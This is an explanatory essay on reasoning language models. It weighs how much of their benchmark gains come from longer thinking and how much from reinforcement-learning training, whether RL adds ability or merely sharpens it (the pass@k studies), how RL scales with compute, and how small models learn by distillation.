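Another weakness probably makes the gain look too small. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if all their progress came from compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and underestimates how much would be needed to match o1's score.

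The estimate also combines the effects of training and longer answers. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5. With extended thinking, it wrote 10 to 20 times as many again. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 therefore leaves out the extra compute used each time the model writes a longer answer, which Ord emphasises.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check because it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and still scored below o1, with 71.4% on GPQA and 36.7% on AIME. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, and each further tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, matching o1 would take about 25 times GPT-4o's compute on GPQA and about 80 times on AIME. These estimates are crude because they extrapolate from only two models, and GPT-4.5 also had better methods. But both fall within Epoch AI's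 range and suggest that a factor of ten is too low for competition mathematics.

### Where the gains were small

Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks in its database. Reasoning models were essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but led by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Their advantage was among the largest in competition mathematics. On OTIS Mock AIME, non-reasoning models improved slowly over time, while reasoning models scored far above them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget had four times the compute-equivalent gain on this benchmark that it had on GPQA.

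Reasoning models were hardly better than non-reasoning models on GeoBench, in which a model must guess where a photograph was taken, and on a creative-writing test by Lech Mazur. Similarly, OpenAI's human raters in 2024 strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in personal writing or text editing.

Epoch AI's main explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. This fits the writing results but not GeoBench, because a program can easily compare a guessed location with the true one. Epoch AI suggests that image understanding may be the bottleneck there, and that companies have put less effort into geography than into mathematics. Both explanations have exceptions. Reasoning models do better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open-ended questions,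 o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably took more compute to train.

Early reasoning models were also unimpressive at long tasks with tools. The website *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, which collects results for o1 and its relatives, lists a test in which models try to reproduce the findings of research papers by running their code. The smaller o1-mini scored 24.4%, against 37.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model. On GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, o1-mini scored 37%, GPT-4o 35%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58%. The comparison with Claude is weak evidence about reasoning training, because it sets a small OpenAI model against a larger one from Anthropic, but the lead of only two points over GPT-4o is informative.

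In one experiment on the site, chain of thought lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 36.3% when the task was to learn a grammar from examples. People also learn this kind of pattern worse when they try to put it into words. The site's compilers warn that researchers mostly test tasks on which they expect an improvement and are less likely to publish disappointing results. The share of tasks that hardly benefit may therefore be larger than Epoch AI's 10%, especially outside benchmarks with short, checkable answers.

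R1's results in software engineering suggest that some of these weaknesses came from what developers had trained the models on. R1 beat V3 by 30 points on contest programming but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because testing a change to a real program takes a long time, which slows training. Software engineering work can in principle be checked, and o3, with ten times o1's reasoning training, was already much better than o1 at METR's long programming tasks.

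## Longer thinking or better training

R1 has had more reasoning training than V3 and writes far more before it answers. Its 41-point lead on AIME 2024 comes from both differences, so the scores alone don't show how much each one contributed.

Suppose researchers could test a model in all four combinations and got these invented scores:

| | Few tokens | Many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 20% | 25% |
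| After reasoning training | 30% | 80% |

The total gain is 60 points. If we add the tokens first, they raise the score from 20% to 25%, and training then raises it to 80%. The tokens account for 5 of the 60 points, or 8%. If we add the training first, it raises the score from 20% to 30%, and the tokens then raise it to 80%, so they account for 50 points, or 83%. In both calculations, 45 points appear only when the model has both the training and the tokens, and we credit those points to whichever change we add second.

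Extra tokens multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.3 before training and by 9.3 after it, so the order in which extra tokens and training are added matters just as much when gains are measured in odds as in percentage points.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A customer who already has the trained model and is deciding whether to pay for long thinking should compare 30% with 80%. A developer whose untrained model can already write at length, and who is deciding whether to pay for reasoning training, should compare 25% with 80%.

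The untrained model with many tokens is the hardest combination to test, because it tends to stop after a short solution and may just repeat itself if forced to continue.

### Two analyses of Claude Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is useful for this question because it can run with or without extended thinking. Its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is the comparison model without reasoning training. Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 but has not said that the two share a base model. Both analyses below assume they do.

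Epoch AI calculated the compute-equivalent gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off and at three thinking budgets. It then divided each gain with thinking on by the gain with thinking off to estimate how much thinking contributed. To use invented numbers, if the gain is 3 with thinking off and 9 with thinking on, then training contributes a factor of 3 and thinking contributes a factor of 9 / 3 = 3. Epoch AI found a roughly even split between the two.

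Ord used the same test data in October 2025 but compared the models at equal numbers of tokens. He plotted 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its output length and drew a straight line through them. He then read off what 3.7 would score if it wrote as little as 3.5. The difference between that score and 3.5's actual score is the part he credits to training, and the rest of the improvement is inference scaling:

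| Test | Training, at equal length | Longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI and Ord disagree mainly because 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with thinking off. Epoch AI's method counts the benefit of the extra tokens as a gain from training, while Ord's counts it as a gain from inference scaling.

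MATH level 5 shows how much difference this makes. On Ord's line, 30 times as many tokens add 28 points, which is about 19 points for each tenfold increase. Writing 2.5 times as many tokens should therefore add

$$19 \times \log_{10} 2.5 \approx 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

With thinking off, 3.7 should then score about 13.5 points above 3.5, with 6 coming from training and 7.5 from longer visible working. Someone who treats thinking-off mode as a measure of training alone would credit training with 13.5 of the 34 points, or 40%, while Ord credits it with 18%. Counting those 7.5 points as training closes most of the gap between Ord's figure and an even split.

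The choice of unit probably doesn't explain the rest of the difference between Epoch AI's and Ord's results. Points near the top of a test take more compute to gain than points in the middle, and thinking adds the points near the top, so converting points to compute should favour thinking on this test. A likelier cause is that Epoch AI combined several thinking budgets, including smaller ones, while Ord looked at the longest chains.

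Ord's token matching is the better method for working out what users will have to keep paying for, but it relies on extending a straight line below the shortest answers that 3.7 gave, and a real curve must flatten before it reaches zero. On Mock AIME, where 3.5 scored low, flattening would mean that 3.7 does better at short lengths than the line predicts, so training would account for more than 4 points. Ord acknowledges this but expects training's share to remain much the smaller one with any reasonable curve. He may also credit reasoning training with too much, because some of that gain would belong to pretraining if 3.7 had a better base model than 3.5.

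Neither analysis includes 3.5 with a long chain of thought. Both add training first and tokens second, like the calculation that gave tokens 83% in the invented example. So Ord's 82% means only that the trained model needs the tokens to reach its best scores. Long chains could still be almost useless to a model without reasoning training.

### What a trained model does with fewer tokens

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's developers had not trained it specifically to write as briefly as 3.5. By contrast, *L1* (2025) describes a small model trained with reinforcement learning to keep to a requested length. This model did significantly better than its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at about the same number of tokens. Its 512-token answers used much the same kinds of reasoning as its 4,096-token answers, but the longer ones contained more checking and two to ten times as many phrases that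 draw a conclusion.

Reasoning training can therefore noticeably improve short answers when a developer makes that a goal. The 4 to 9 points that Ord found for Claude may reflect what Anthropic trained for in early 2025 rather than a limit of such training.

More recent models also score high with reasoning off. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests into an Intelligence Index. According to its *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026 scores 45 on this index with reasoning off, 8 points above the median for comparable models. At its highest effort setting, the model scores 57, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

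The model wrote 12 million tokens on the index with reasoning off and 54.3 million at maximum effort. Because it still writes a lot with reasoning off, the 12-point difference measures the effect of writing 4.5 times as much, not the total effect of written steps. The difference is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 34 with reasoning off, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' data. If the index stayed comparable, scores with reasoning off rose 11 points in nine months, almost as much as GPT-6 Astra gains from reasoning at full effort. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply over the same months, so part of the rise probably comes from a better base model, although training after pretraining also improved.

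That explanation doesn't work for the years before. GPT-5.2's base model had a loss close to GPT-4's and higher than GPT-4.5's. Yet with reasoning off, GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GPQA, about the same as GPT-4.5. It also scored 51% on AIME 2025, while GPT-4.5 scored 37% on AIME 2024. The two sets of scores come from different testers, and GPT-5.2 may have written longer replies. Still, OpenAI seems to have used later training to match a much larger pretraining run, and the benefit remained without a separate thinking stage.

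### Where longer thinking stops helping

Moving GPT-6 Astra from its second-highest effort setting to its highest roughly doubles the time per task, from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes, but raises its Artificial Analysis score only from 55 to 57.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 19 models with downloadable weights. They ran the models on five mathematics and science tests and estimated how many arithmetic operations each model used per question. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, then levelled off at a point that depended on the test. That point came at moderate compute on GSM8K and a sample of MATH, and at much higher compute on GPQA and AIME 2025.

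Some small models matched much larger ones by writing more. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens needs about as much arithmetic as a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000, ignoring the extra computation for attention over a longer text. Prucs and colleagues found models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that reached the accuracy of models with over 30 billion while using less compute. A longer chain of thought can substitute for a bigger model, but only until accuracy levels off.

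In 97% of cases in the study, models also used more compute on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Hard questions make a model both write more and fail more often, so comparing its long answers with its short ones understates the value of extra tokens. Measuring that value requires comparing different token budgets on the same questions, as in Ord's analysis.

Prucs and colleagues also report that newer models get more accuracy for their compute, and they suggest reasoning training as a cause. This trend is weaker evidence than it seems because they divide accuracy by the logarithm of compute. A model with 60% accuracy gets a value of 4.3 if it uses $10^{14}$ operations per question and 4.0 if it uses ten times as many. A rising value therefore mostly reflects higher accuracy and only slightly reflects lower compute use.

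### What more reinforcement learning buys

The analyses of Claude looked at the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. A company that already has a reasoning model can then scale up its reinforcement learning, its thinking time, or both.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. On the chart for thinking time, this raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. On the chart for reinforcement learning, it raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, which gives this approximate rule for scores in the middle of the range:

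$$\text{score} \approx \text{constant} + 30 \log_{10} I + 15 \log_{10} R,$$

where $I$ is the compute for each answer and $R$ is the compute for reinforcement learning. To get the same gain from training as from thinking, a company has to square the factor. Ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about three times more thinking, and 10,000 times more is worth 100 times more.

Two later comparisons fit the rule. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows the AIME score rising from 26% to 88% as training increases by a factor of about 10,000. Between o1 and o3, reinforcement learning grew about tenfold, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but the GPT-5 comparison can't test the rule because OpenAI hasn't published the amount.

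The exchange rate may still overstate the effect of reinforcement learning, because some of the gains on the training charts come from longer answers. The comparison between o1 and o3 avoids this problem by measuring how many tokens each model uses to reach the same score. But if o3 had a better base model, as Epoch AI thinks possible, that comparison also overstates the effect of reinforcement learning.

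Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain at first. A tenfold increase barely raised a company's total training bill and let it get the same results with a third of the tokens on every question. It is no longer a bargain once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining. A chart that xAI showed with Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that point.

Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies put the equivalent increase in inference at about 1,000 times. Squaring that factor gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's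 electricity. The figure is the product of several rough estimates, one of them from a study of board games, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but even a 10,000-fold increase would be out of reach for now.

### Why it might scale poorly

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord offers an explanation based on information. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information it couldn't already predict. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit, and averages about 0.29 bits if the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Pretraining therefore supplies at least 30,000 times as much information per token, and millions of times as much for tasks that take a million tokens.

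Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that bits differ in value. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever is. For example, the marks for R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million training answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose by 62 points. Either a model can learn a great deal from a few bits, or the base model needed only a little guidance to use what it had already learned.

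Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow improvements for this reason. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found partial support for this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The training sometimes transferred to other subjects, so the gains can be narrow but are not always.

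### Ceilings that can move

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying the shape of the whole curve. They fitted

$$s(C) = s_0 + \frac{A - s_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $s_0$ is the score at the start, $A$ the ceiling, $C$ the compute for reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and $B$ the steepness. Take a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 1,000 GPU-hours. It scores 45% after 1,000 hours, 57% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase adds less than 3 points.

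The formula predicted real runs well. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half.

The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the amount of training. In one early comparison, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular changes to the method only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. A company that finds a better method can therefore do better than Ord's exchange rate, which he derived from the methods OpenAI used for o1 and o3.

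Khatri and colleagues also raised the model's ceiling by increasing the answer length allowed during training from 14,000 tokens to 32,000, although the model improved more slowly at first. As in the invented example, additional training helped more when the model could think for longer. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. The two models differed in more than size, but the result suggests that reasoning training also helps more when the base model is stronger.

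These curves are less useful for long-range forecasts. Cheng and colleagues derived both an S-shaped and a straight-line law from a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, then checked how well early results predicted later ones. The predictions were more reliable for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used only twice the compute used for the fit, far less than Ord's millionfold extrapolation.

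### Microsoft's long climb

Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes one of the longest public runs of reinforcement learning. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and tried to remove text written by AI. It then began reinforcement learning without showing the model any examples of long reasoning. The model's starting point was cleaner than that of DeepSeek's, whose web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

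Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of reinforcement learning steps. The final model, which has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore did not stop early in this case, although AIME can't show whether they were levelling off because the scores are already nearly perfect.

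Microsoft doubled the maximum answer length four times during the run, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the later part of the curve reflects both more training and more room to think. If actual answers had become 16 times as long, that would be equivalent to a 256-fold increase in reinforcement learning by Ord's exchange rate. Answers probably grew by less than the limit did, but the rise in the curve still can't be attributed to training alone.

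The reward also affected how much the model wrote. For most of the run, Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty equal to 0.25 × the share of attempts that solved the problem × the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. An answer of half the maximum length lost 0.10 on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solved 10% of the time. The penalty thus encouraged short answers to easy problems while still allowing long reasoning on hard ones. Microsoft AI dropped it in the last stage.

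### Long reasoning as training data

Ord treats long chains of thought as extra computation that has to be repeated for every question. The main reply is that a developer can also use them to train its next model. If o1 needs 50,000 tokens to find a solution, the developer can keep the successful attempt, cut the dead ends and teach a later model to reach the answer more directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, improved in a similar way. It searched through many possible moves, then trained its network to pick the good ones with less searching.

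Microsoft AI reused reasoning in this way several times. When a training run collapsed or a better base model became available, the company took correct solutions from the earlier reinforcement learning and trained the new starting model to imitate them. About a million solutions were enough for the new model to match the one that had produced them, and reinforcement learning then continued. Solutions from several late stages of the run worked better than those from the final version only, perhaps because they were more varied. A company therefore doesn't have to repeat all its reinforcement learning for each new base model, which weakens Ord's argument about training costs.

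The reply is weaker against his argument about the cost of use, because a model that imitates long solutions will also write long ones. Microsoft found that choosing the shortest solutions worked worse than choosing at random. The reply also depends on having a way to recognise good solutions. Microsoft discarded science and mathematics questions whose answers it could not verify, and many valuable tasks have no answer key.

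There is separate evidence that training can shorten the thinking itself. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta penalised its Muse Spark model for using too many reasoning tokens during reinforcement learning, a process Meta calls thought compression. Ord's comparison also supports this, since o3 needed only a third of o1's tokens for the same score.

Companies can use these savings to work on harder problems, so total token use may keep rising even as each problem takes fewer tokens. But the best models of 2026 do not always write the most. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used 54.3 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 72.6 million. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place among coding agents and used the fewest tokens of those tested. However, OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per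 token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers save less than the token counts suggest.

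## Whether reasoning training adds ability or draws it out

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the base model could already solve most of those problems on a lucky attempt, part of that gain comes from ability it acquired in pretraining. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model many more attempts at each problem.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 50 tries on average. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

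$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k,$$

which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for 10, 64% for 50 and 99% for 256.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate. Researchers therefore sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers contains a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct answer among 50, pass@10 is 20%. The researchers then average the results over all the problems in a test.

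A model with a much better pass@1 can have a worse pass@k. On a test of two problems, for example, a base model might solve each problem 2% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The trained model's pass@1 is then 45%, against 2% for the base model. But its pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts.

### Base models catch up

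Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, and found this kind of crossover in almost every comparison. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on tests from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

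The trained models were far ahead on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

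Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it along the way, on the 2,000 competition problems it was learning from and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
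| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often reduces the total number of problems it can solve. Researchers call this sharpening. As further evidence, the trained model's answers were quite predictable to the base model, though they checked this on only two problems.

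Newer work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The guide concludes without qualification that such training does not expand what a model can do, but this result is weak support for that claim, since the drop would be a single problem on a 30-question test. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

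### Lucky guesses

Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on AIME is not good evidence of reasoning.

To check for this problem, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models had solved. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of thought. On AIME, they removed questions that were easy to guess and checked the hardest of the rest. The base model had a valid solution for five out of six, not counting an ambiguous case. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for their programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

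Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, got a different result when they checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 contest, which the base model could not have seen in pretraining. The advantage was much less clear on easier tests, and there was none on Minerva.

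An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and read some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so it may also have rated solutions in a similar style higher. Still, the study is good evidence that lucky guesses explain part of the crossover on AIME.

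Rewarding only the final answer can also improve a model's reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. Under the GRPO formula, sound attempts get an average advantage of about 1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

### Too many passes over too few problems

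The results in Yue and colleagues' table look partly like ordinary overfitting. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and most of the fall in pass@256 happened then.

At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the 2,000 training problems. DeepSeek went through R1-Zero's problems only 1.6 times, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, but had the model write more than ten times as many answers. The result for a small model trained repeatedly on a small set of problems may not apply to a large company's training run.

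Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training can expand what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model had really begun to explore. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a possible reason why length matters. It found that trained models often stay so close to their base model that a linear approximation describes the change well. With longer training on unfamiliar tasks, a model can gradually move further from its base and learn to solve more of them. However, Wen and colleagues point out that *ProRL* also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

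*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found evidence that training both draws out existing ability and adds to it. A small Qwen model got 29 selected GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and they attribute part of such gains to better reasoning.

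A falling average can also hide newly solved problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. That alone is weak evidence, because a base model with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time and might well succeed in the next 256. More convincingly, pass@256 rose above the base model's when the researchers restricted learning to the hardest group of problems, whereas restricting it to easier groups could lower pass@256. So at least some of the narrowing seems to come from continuing to train on problems the model already handles well.

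### When a rare solution counts as an ability

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as everything it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition leaves almost nothing to dispute, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, but defend their test by arguing that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible.

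Those attempts are useful if someone can check them. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep the one that works. But a model that is right only 2% of the time is almost no use to a student who has a mathematics question and can't check the answers. About five of the 256 answers will be right, but the student can't tell which, and taking the most common answer won't help.

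Sharpening can also produce something new when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve it about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have found the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts.

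Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, saw something like this in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. A move with a 4% probability would often turn up in sixteen tries, but a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 15,600 attempts on average. Reinforcement learning also made wrong moves more likely on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models.

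Reinforcement learning still needs an occasional success to reward. In the artificial tasks of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), it helped only models that already produced a complete solution sometimes; mastering the individual steps was not enough. After the researchers taught a model to combine steps, it occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model needs some outside structure before it can learn from problems it always fails.

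If base models already have the ability to reason, it should be possible to draw it out without training. *NeuReasoner* (2026) tested this by guiding base models through a problem in separate stages. This produced strong reasoning in several settings, but reasoning models were still better at decisions under uncertainty, such as how far to pump up a balloon that may burst.

### Which base models benefit

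Most of these experiments start from a finished base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially, so the training increased the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. The reported scores exclude runs in which some of the earliest copies failed to improve.

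When Bansal and colleagues began by training the model to imitate worked solutions, as most companies do, the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that sharpening comes from the imitation stage and not from reinforcement learning itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested showed sharpening even though they had also skipped that stage. Qwen's pretraining data may have contained many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while some of the base models in Yue and colleagues' study overtook their trained versions only after hundreds.

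On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning helped less. A model four times larger scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. The small model gained much more from reinforcement learning when it was also trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics.

The larger model had seen only 12.5 tokens per parameter, though, fewer than the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, varied the amount of text for models of the same two sizes. These are their average scores on mathematics before and after reinforcement learning:

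| Pretraining tokens | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 12.1% → 18.0% | 11.3% → 15.7% |
| 160 billion | 12.8% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 27.8% |

With enough text, the larger model scored far higher. Reinforcement learning added between 4 and 6 points in all four cases, so nearly all of the larger model's lead existed before reinforcement learning began. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that size improves a model's score before reinforcement learning more than it improves the gain from it. Qi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped more after extra pretraining on mathematics, and that some scores got worse without that pretraining.

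Shen and colleagues turned the relationship into a formula. In their chess models, the score after reinforcement learning was roughly

$$R = f(L) + B \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $C$ the compute for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. A lower loss went with a higher score almost without exception. The slope $B$ was steeper for models that had seen more pretraining text. If one model gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and a better-pretrained one gains 8, a hundredfold increase widens the gap between them by 6 points. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

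This is the best evidence so far that pretraining and reasoning training reinforce each other, although the models were tiny by commercial standards. If large models behave the same way, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025, when its pretraining loss was flat, had to come from more or better training after pretraining. The lower losses of 2026 should then have made its models more capable before reinforcement learning and increased the gain from each further round of it.

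Reinforcement learning still matters under the formula. For pass@1, the best share of compute to spend on it rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget for the smallest model in this comparison grew. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

### Small models that learn from large ones

A small model can also learn by imitating a reasoning model's answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a score of only 47.0% for a Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. With a later recipe called DAPO, the same base model scored about 50%.

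In tests by Yue and colleagues, this imitation added ability, unlike reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. But R1 gained the ability through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, so the small model's gain comes partly from the larger model's pretraining. A company that already has the best model has no stronger one to imitate.

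How much a small model gains depends on the number of training examples as well as its size. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's models with Qwen models trained on about a thousand long solutions. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's model scored 91.4% on MATH and the Qwen model scored 87.0%. At 1.5 billion, the scores were 81.8% and 42.6%, though DeepSeek may have started from a base model that was better at mathematics.

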